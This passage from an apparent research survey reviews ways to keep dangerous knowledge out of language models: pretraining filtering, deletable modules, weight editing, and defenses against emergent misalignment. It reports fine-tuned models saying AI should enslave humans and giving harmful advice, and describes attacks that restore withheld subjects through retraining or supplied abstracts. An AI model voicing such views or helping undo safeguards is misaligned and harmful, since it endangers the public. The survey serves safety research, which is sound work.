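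- **The general neurons came to depend on the others.** Both groups contributed to every prediction during training, so the general neurons adjusted to the output of the memorization neurons. Removing the memorization neurons made predictions on new stories worse, and the damage grew as training went on.

A developer who confined a dangerous subject to its own neurons in the same way could face both problems.

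#### Memorization sinks

The researchers' own design leaves 70% of the neurons in certain layers active for all text. The other 30% are memorization sinks. Each document has an identification number that determines which sinks, about 30% of them, are active whenever that document appears. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

This relies on general patterns building up differently from the details of single documents. Many documents teach the same general patterns, so those patterns grow stronger in the shared neurons. The details of a single document help only with that document, and training on other text keeps overwriting them in the shared neurons. A sink is inactive for most other text, so the details last longer there. For the same reason, the shared neurons can't come to depend on any particular sink.

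After Ghosal and colleagues deleted the sinks, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories was about two-thirds as high as that of a model that had never memorized them, while an ordinary model's was close to zero. They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on web text mixed with repeated stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, again with little or no harm to general performance.

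The design still worked when 10% of the repeated documents had inconsistent identification numbers, but much less well at 50%. General performance fell more in smaller models. The researchers have not tested whether deliberate attacks could still extract the memorized text. They suggest labelling text by topic instead of by document, which would turn the sinks into removable modules for particular subjects.

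None of this offers a way to delete the general ability and keep the memorized content. The sinks hold only what the shared neurons have not already learned, so a model reduced to its sinks probably could not even recite its documents. Doshi and colleagues saw something similar in arithmetic, where deleting the rule also removed most of the correct training answers.

### Which abilities depend on memorized content

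Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a way to separate memorized content in a model that has already finished ordinary training. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, start from how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. At the end of training, moving the weights a distance *d* in some direction raises the loss by roughly

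½ × *c* × *d*²

where *c* is the curvature in that direction. A direction with high curvature is one where small changes do a lot of damage.

For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because slight changes along them break the exact recall. Averaged over many texts, though, these directions look flat, while directions that serve shared mechanisms look curved. To use invented numbers, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and 0 for 999 other texts has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

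Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They split certain weight matrices into components that each respond to one pattern in a layer's input and produce one pattern in its output. They estimated each component's curvature by multiplying the strength of its input pattern by how strongly the loss responds to its output pattern. They then kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

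Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterwards it could continue 3.4%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit had a general cost, but different abilities suffered very unequally:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
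| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model did worse at mathematics mainly because it made arithmetic errors. In one word problem, it wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts also fell more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

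*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports a similar division in a language model with a built-in module, called Engram, that looks up stored information. With the module switched off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never trained without the module, so some of the loss may come from its sudden removal.

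Merullo and colleagues point out that, besides memorized text, flat directions might hold precise mechanisms that the model rarely uses, possibly including those for arithmetic. They also expect that memorized passages may resurface after further training, so the edit may suppress recitation without removing it. The location of memorized content also seems to vary between models. Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25 of 32, but Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that the lower layers of another family of models were the most involved in memorization.

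Practical interest in this research is mostly in preserving generalization rather than blocking it. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wants to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that might work better without it. A developer trying to block general competence would need to delete the core and keep the knowledge. The curved directions support reading and reasoning, so a model without them would probably struggle to understand questions it has the facts to answer.

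### What selective blocking costs

How much a useful skill suffers when broad training is withheld depends mostly on how much it has in common with other skills. If it has little in common with them, as in driving, narrow data may be enough and the developer has nothing to block. If it has a lot in common with them, withholding training on the other skills could prevent the model from learning the useful one at all, as happened with composite parity.

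Training a general model and then cutting it down avoids that problem, and the loss of useful performance can be small, as with Jha's coding model. But the developer first has to build the general model, which the strategy was supposed to prevent. Anyone who obtains that model can use it instead of the smaller version. Jha's fine-tuning result also suggests that the smaller version may not stay narrow for long.

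Michaud and colleagues ask whether a general model is a large collection of separate, task-specific circuits or whether its intelligence comes from one unified algorithm. No experiment has settled this. In the first case, it should be possible to move the wanted circuits into a strong narrow model. In the second, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be impossible. Jha's results point to a mixture, since half of the experts were almost irrelevant to coding, yet keeping only the coding specialists broke the model.

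Blocking specialized facts seems to harm a model's useful skills much less than blocking general reasoning. In the Goodfire experiments, a model could lose many rare facts and still reason about a text it was given. That is encouraging if a danger lies in specialized knowledge that few documents contain, but the model could still reason with that knowledge if someone supplied it in the prompt.

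## Withholding dangerous subjects in pretraining, and teaching them back

A developer who wants a model to lack dangerous facts but still reason well can leave the whole subject out of pretraining. This is the best-tested alternative to blocking generalization, since the model still generalizes normally from the data it is trained on. Researchers have trained models with billions of weights on filtered data and then tried to teach them the missing subject.

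### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, withheld biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, the last 50 billion of which included extra scientific and instructional text. Their filter has two stages:

1. **A blocklist.** A program searches every document for technical terms that another language model had picked out of 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this stage.
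2. **A classifier.** A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer removes those above a threshold.

The stricter of their two filters skipped the classifier and removed all the documents the blocklist caught, 8–9% of the total. The other used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed about 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

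The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, while guessing would score 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably drop.

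In the relearning test, the researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the withheld subject over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it at the end. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when the model reads harmful text. It wore off even when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, whereas the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from those articles.

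O'Brien and colleagues point out that 305 million tokens is a small amount, equal to 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers expect the text to be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

#### With the information in the prompt

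An attacker might be able to supply the missing information in the prompt, without retraining the model. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of scientific papers, and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but left the general ability to read and apply them, which developers want in every other subject.

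Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

The researchers also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data. At best, this slowed relearning slightly, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. Corrupting the training data was just as unreliable in Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

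### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents wastes text when only one sentence is about the unwanted subject, and it misses stray sentences in documents that stay. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their classifier uses context to distinguish a virus in a patient from one in a computer. During training, they either ignored the model's errors on medical tokens or, more effectively, replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

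The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model would need 7,000 times less computing than the largest filtered model to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were filtered instead, it would need only about 30 times less. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss elsewhere.

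A moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute, so a factor of 7,000 does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. The exam results are easier to interpret.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might "grok dangerous capabilities" from the few samples a filter misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is a mild precedent, since it learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

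### Modules that a developer can delete

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to offer virology abilities to a trusted laboratory and withhold them from everyone else would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that produces both from one training run.

Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP. GRAM places a small extra module beside it for every restricted subject, and the layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on. The original MLPs and all the other shared weights form the core. In the main experiment, training worked like this:

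1. **General text.** The core makes the predictions and learns from them. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.
2. **Restricted text, such as virology.** The core and the virology module make the predictions together. The module always learns from them, while the core learns from only about half of these batches. The other modules do nothing.
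3. **After training.** The developer deletes the modules for subjects that a particular version should not cover. With four modules, one model has 16 possible configurations.

The first step addresses a problem Ghosal and colleagues had. When they divided neurons strictly, the general neurons came to depend on the ones the researchers planned to delete. In the second step, the general weights are not strictly frozen while the model learns from restricted text, although the main explanation in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them that way. Deleting the virology module therefore does not delete everything the model learned from virology papers.

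#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure ability by comparison with an ordinary model of the same size that trained on all the data. They record the ordinary model's loss on each subject throughout training and fit a curve to it:

*L*(*s*) = *A* × (*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

Here *s* is the number of training steps, and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are fitted constants. To calculate any other model's compute ratio, they find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss and divide that step number by the ordinary model's total number of steps. If the ordinary model trained for 24,000 steps and had reached the other model's loss by step 12,000, the ratio is 0.5.

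Their first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics. They treated four topics as restricted and trained a network with 26 million weights. They compared GRAM with five other methods, including these three:

- **Data filtering**, with a separate model for each set of permitted topics.
- **LoRA**, which trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and adds a small set of extra weights for each restricted topic.
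- **MaxEnt**, an unlearning method that takes a model trained on everything and makes its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

These are the average compute ratios. The last column gives the ratio after a brief attempt to teach the withheld topics back:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics withheld | Withheld topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
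| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matches filtering in every column. MaxEnt loses almost all of its effect, as one would expect if unlearning suppresses an ability and the other methods keep the model from learning it.

The researchers also varied how often the core learned from restricted stories. Going from never to always raised the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and the ratio on withheld topics from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer can isolate a subject more strictly by letting the core learn from it less often, but the model then performs somewhat worse on other subjects.

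#### Real subjects and larger models

The next experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

GRAM and LoRA again performed much like filtering on general text, the subjects they kept and the subjects they withheld. They needed about as much computing as one ordinary training run, while filtering needed five runs to produce the five versions tested. The researchers then retrained every model on about half a million tokens from each withheld subject, for up to 200 passes. MaxEnt regained nearly the ordinary model's performance on those subjects, while filtering, GRAM and LoRA resisted relearning much better.

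GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when labels were missing. When only half of the training data was labelled, filtering left the unlabelled restricted text in the general data, and the filtered model's compute ratio on withheld subjects was 0.85. GRAM trained all its parts on unlabelled text, and its ratio was only 0.60. Once a module has started to specialize in a subject, it apparently does most of the learning from further text on that subject, labelled or not.

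Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this effect with an earlier method that confines a subject to a small, fixed part of the network. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and then deleted the part reserved for Spanish. The remaining model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If this continues in much larger models, it would partly address the worry about samples that slip through a filter.

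Roland and colleagues repeated their comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping the restricted text at 1% of the general text. Whether they used filtering, GRAM or LoRA, the compute ratio on withheld subjects fell as the models grew, while general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's.

Larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, but this is partly due to the test's design. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which was roughly 22% of the subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The researchers acknowledge that this shrinking share would produce such a trend, so the trend is not evidence that larger models are harder to retrain.

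### What a model learns from permitted text

A falling compute ratio means only that the filtered model is further behind an ordinary model of its own size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the withheld subjects, in absolute terms, than the smaller ones. The absolute level matters more, because the danger depends on what a model can do, not on how it compares with an unreleased model.

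Some of this ability may come from restricted text that reached the core. But filtered models never trained on the labelled restricted text, so much of the ability must come from permitted data. In the children's stories, a filtered model predicted topics it had never trained on as well as the ordinary model did when it was 78% of the way through training. Most of what a small model needs to predict a story about aliens also helps it predict other stories. Larger ordinary models learn more that is specific to a subject, and Roland and colleagues suggest this is why the gap widens with size.

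Loss is a crude way to investigate this, because a model can predict the wording of a virology paper without understanding viruses. Chess has definite rules, so it is easier to tell what a model has learned. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of chess games but withheld one skill, how to respond when the king is in check. They left the responses to check in the text but excluded the model's errors on them from the training loss.

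The resulting model put about half of its probability (0.48) on moves that ignored the check, compared with 0.02 for a fully trained model, so it had not properly learned the rule. Among the legal replies, however, it ranked the player's actual move first in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. Models trained only on games without any checks did nearly as well, so almost all of the ability to pick the best legal reply came from training on positions without a check.

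#### A formula for partial withholding

Marosi and Antal also worked out what happens when a filter misses some of the examples. They compare models that are equally good at everything else. If *f* is the share of the skill's examples that training still uses, the odds that a model gives to a correct reply are

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fully trained model gives odds of 50 to 1, or 98%, and a model trained with none of the examples gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. A filter that misses a tenth of the examples leaves odds of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 to 1, or about 86%. Removing nine-tenths of the examples therefore removes much less than nine-tenths of the ability.

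The formula accurately predicted the results for the chess rule and for knowledge of capital cities in a model with 7 billion weights. Other skills followed a similar pattern but needed fitted constants. As the chess models improved, permitted data accounted for a smaller share of what full training would have taught them about check. This supports Roland and colleagues' explanation for the widening gap.

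### How much training brings a subject back

Permitted data also makes relearning cheaper. When Marosi and Antal restored the withheld examples, their most advanced chess models learned the rule with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed. (The figure is 3–7.5% including a short warm-up that used none of the withheld examples.)

To test whether trained models learn any new rule quickly, the researchers scrambled which moves counted as correct replies. New models learned the real and scrambled rules equally fast. Models that had trained on everything except check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. They had already learned something specific to the real rule from positions where it did not apply.

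As the models improved at the rest of chess, they needed even less training to relearn the withheld skill, but their test scores on that skill barely showed this. Among models from several domains that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, the score predicted which of two would relearn it with less training only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on their general progress predicted it 85% of the time. So a developer who finds that a model can't do something dangerous still doesn't know how much training it would need to learn it.

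These results explain how filtering could leave larger models further behind on medicine in Rathi and Radford's experiments, even though those models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up.

#### Why the estimates differ so much

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtered models harder to retrain. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that their filter had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table compares their results with two other relearning tests:

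| Experiment | Model and withheld subject | Target of the retraining | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights, dangerous biology | Answering test questions | Still resistant at 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights, biology | Ordinary model's loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85–92 million after filtering, 92 million after deleting the reserved part, 13 million after unlearning |
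| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights, medicine | Ordinary model's loss on medical journal articles | 0.10 million after filtering, 2.09 million with the extra steps |

A filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to reach its target performance in one experiment, while a filtered model in another had still not reached its target after 305 million. The difference in targets probably explains much of this gap. Shilov and colleagues' ordinary model was trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, so another model had to learn a lot to match it on similar articles. Glarou and Jaggi's ordinary model was trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could approach its loss on journal articles partly by learning how such articles are written. Answering factual questions, by contrast, requires learning the facts.

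The results for unlearning also depend on the model it is applied to. Shilov and colleagues used RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards random values, on a model that had already learned biology. Rathi and Radford also found RMU easier to undo than filtering. In their largest model, undoing token removal took 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that was already filtered, and found the combination slightly more durable than filtering alone.

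The extra steps in *DETER* made relearning take 20 times as much training in the largest model and 3 times as much in the smallest, and reduced general performance only slightly. The models got worse at medical text well beyond the documents used in those steps, so the block itself generalized. The method is closer to deliberately blocking an ability than filtering is, and resembles what SOPHON attempted with image models. But on medical exam questions, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack, at about 16 million tokens.

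### Missing knowledge and memorizing compared

A filtered model fails at a subject because it lacks the facts, whereas a memorizing model has seen relevant examples but can't extend them to new cases. An attacker would therefore need a different approach for each.

To restore a filtered subject, the attacker has to find suitable text, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect. Blocked generalization may be easier to undo. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the network learned the missing rule after more training on the same examples, so an attacker who has the weights and the training data would only need to change the training settings. Even without the data, the attacker might get much of it from the model, since a network that has memorized its examples can reproduce the answers. Filtering is safer in this respect because the material is in neither the model nor its training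 data.

Blocking generalization would work better than filtering once an attacker supplies information. Filtered models could answer questions from an abstract because they could read and reason. The chess models relearned the withheld rule with little training because they had generalized from the rest of the game. A model that only memorized could not apply a new abstract to a new question and would probably have little or no head start in relearning, but it would also be useless for almost everything else.

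This second advantage is an inference from how filtered models fail. Researchers have tested relearning in filtered language models with up to 7 billion weights, but apparently not in a language model kept in a memorizing regime.

A developer might hope to combine the two approaches by filtering out most documents on a subject and relying on the model to memorize the few that remain. Under the efficiency theory, this could work if those documents fall below a critical dataset size, but the chess experiments are discouraging. Marosi and Antal's formula still held for models trained on as little as 1% of the examples of replies to check. Ability rose smoothly from the level that permitted data had already provided, with no sign of a threshold below which the remaining examples had no effect.

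## Fine-tuning: keeping a learned behaviour from spreading

A developer may want a model to learn something from narrow data without applying it everywhere. Researchers have tried to do this in fine-tuning, mostly with data that teaches a model to behave badly in one subject. Their studies measure behaviour and dispositions, not abilities. A model that starts giving reckless medical advice after fine-tuning usually knew enough to give it before, so the results apply to dangerous capabilities only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because the researchers want the model to generalize within one subject but not beyond it.

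### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests. Every request was answered with code that had a security flaw, without comment or warning. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. Its behaviour also changed on subjects unrelated to code. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, or gave harmful advice in reply to harmless questions. The researchers first reported this effect in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

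They measured it with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and incoherent answers were excluded. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was only 6% on a wider set of 48.

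In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained on these answers did not become similarly misaligned. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends more on the apparent intent behind the answers than on the code itself.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion weights. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured misalignment rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and each intervention below needs its own control.

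Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalization. They ran the original models on 822 everyday prompts and measured how far the internal activity for each prompt was from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The learned behaviour therefore weakens with distance from the fine-tuning data, and a developer who wants to contain it has to make it weaken much faster.

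### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving bad advice about everything. Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied why training tends to produce the broader solution. They found that it requires a smaller change to the weights, measured by the norm of the change, and is more stable (summarised in Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*).

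To suppress the spread, Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × KL(new model, original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. Suppose the original gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the new model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. If it reverses them, the divergence is 1.76, so a penalty on the divergence discourages reversals much more than small adjustments.

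The model lost the narrow solution after minimal further training without the penalty, and its misalignment spread. Many of the small-network blocks had the same weakness.

Nadaf's experiments suggest why the broad solution might be easier to learn. Nadaf had a 14-billion-weight model read the same answers twice before any fine-tuning, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The differences in internal activity between the two readings lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf added these directions to the original model's activity, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. If a model already represents a reckless speaker in a similar way across subjects, fine-tuning only has to strengthen that representation to produce broad misalignment, while learning a narrow behaviour would also require confining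 it to one subject.

#### How far circuit efficiency explains this

This resembles circuit efficiency, in which training favours the solution with the smaller weight norm, but the resemblance is only suggestive. The arithmetic networks could either learn a rule or memorize a table of answers, whereas both solutions here are rules. A model that has learned to give bad advice only about medicine still gives it when asked new medical questions, so it has not memorized its training data, and there is no obvious equivalent of the critical dataset size.

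Emergent misalignment and grokking also have different training dynamics. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers turned off weight decay, and the probability of misaligned answers followed the same course as before. When they trained for more than one epoch, that probability levelled off instead of jumping late. They concluded that the two phenomena are different. Removing weight decay was a mild intervention, since the default was only 0.01, but nobody has shown that the two share a mechanism.

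#### Stopping in time

If a model learns a narrow behaviour first and generalizes it later, a developer could stop training in between. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping early works in most cases and keeps over 90% of task performance. When a company offers fine-tuning without access to intermediate versions of the model, developers can instead lower the learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

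Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, misalignment became noticeable at about step 40, while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None gave better general alignment at an equal or lower training loss. These findings can all be true, since stopping early means accepting a somewhat higher training loss. Early stopping may be enough for a developer who can accept 90% of a skill, but further training on the same data would push the model past the stopping point.

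### Penalties on the model's outputs

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to contain the spread. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on bad answers in four subjects: code, law, medicine and security. They also tested whether each method lets a model learn a harmless but unusual task, arithmetic in which the symbols have swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The misalignment figures are averages over the four subjects:

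| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Correct answers in swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Steering towards "evil" | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35% |
| Mixing in selected data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36% |

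The third column is the intended lesson, so a high figure there is a success, however odd that looks.

The KL penalty blocked about 92% of the spread, but it also blocked nearly half of the intended learning, and the model learned nothing about swapped arithmetic. The penalty discourages wanted and unwanted changes alike, so it hinders learning on any task where the right answers are very different from the original model's. It did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions about Faroese texts, where the penalized model scored 45% and an ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 42%. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

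Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the same examples that taught the model the new behaviour, so the penalty directly conflicted with learning it. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) applied it to separate examples of aligned behaviour. Used this way, the penalty outperformed more sophisticated methods among the seven they compared, but they still found a consistent tradeoff between capability and alignment.

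Steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. Of the methods in the table, it blocked the most spread, but it also weakened the behaviour the model was meant to learn. It failed badly in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but with strong steering, accuracy fell to 38%.

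The best overall method was to mix in 5% of ordinary training examples. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that models misaligned on purpose predict much worse than the aligned model does, and left out refusals. The model still learned the narrow behaviour, and the method nearly eliminated its spread on their test questions.

### Blocking features inside the model

Other methods act on particular parts of a model's internal activity. In concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), the developer picks out directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning. If *h* is the internal activity and *v* a direction of length 1, the model continues with

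*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

For *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). Training then has to find a solution that doesn't use the first coordinate.

Nadaf removed the directions for a reckless speaker. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. But a score for the narrow behaviour also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000, so by this measure the model had not learned that behaviour. Nadaf cautions that both scores use the same alignment scale, so anything that improves all answers automatically lowers the narrow-behaviour score. The experiment doesn't show whether a developer could have blocked the spread without also blocking the narrow behaviour.

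Removing the directions worked less well once a model had already learned the bad behaviour, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried editing the weights after fine-tuning. In one model, the edit only weakly suppressed the misalignment. About 97% of the reckless-speaker representation was still inside the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared, and the same artificial push as before brought the misalignment back.

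It is also hard to choose which direction to remove. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from several fine-tuned models and found that it depends on the training data. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its misalignment increased. This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding of shared directions, although Nadaf took those from a model before fine-tuning and used a different method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), whose results Nadaf reports, found that a small change of technique can also increase misalignment. It rose from 24% to 51% when they steered a model away from the unwanted direction during training instead of removing the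 direction.

Concept ablation was also less effective against the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves of its subject in a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that removing five directions during training reduced these traces only modestly.

#### A penalty on twenty features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a softer constraint. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of separate features, and choose the features to block in three steps:

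1. Compare the original model with a misaligned one and list the features that changed most.
2. Keep those that cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned one.
3. Rank them by how much they change behaviour before the answers become incoherent, and take the top 20.

They then fine-tune the original model again, with a penalty whenever one of these features moves in the harmful direction. If a feature has a strength of 2 in the original and 5 in the new model, the penalty is (5 − 2)² = 9. If its strength falls to 1, there is no penalty. The penalty does not apply to any other change in the model.

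Using features found from bad financial advice, the method reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects. The intended behaviour fell by only 4% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. In the researchers' own comparison, this was a better tradeoff than KL penalties, steering or inoculation prompting achieved.

That result came after one epoch. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer on the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty still in force. To test whether the later layers had learned to get around the block, they froze those layers, but misalignment still returned. They searched the model again and found new features in the same layer that could also produce misalignment. Blocking both sets of features kept the misalignment rate lower. Training evidently still pushed the model towards the broad solution,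 which it could reach through different features.

This is the most informative result here for anyone who wants to block a capability the same way. The block weakened within a few more passes over a small dataset, even though the developer controlled the whole training process, knew exactly what to block and had a test for it.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, change only the text of the training examples, adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They leave the instruction out when they use the model. In a simple test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but replied in English without it.

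Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so if it already makes Spanish likely, training on Spanish does little to change the model's general behaviour. The instruction has to describe the behaviour being trained. A similar instruction that didn't mention flawed code did not protect against emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment on three datasets, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour without being told to.

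Kaczér and colleagues got a weaker result in their 7-billion-weight model, where inoculation removed only about 40% of the spread, but it worked much better in a 32-billion-weight model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea in an extra training stage before fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment outside the trained subject from 41% to 17%, about as much as ordinary inoculation prompting did.

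#### Behaviour that returns on cue

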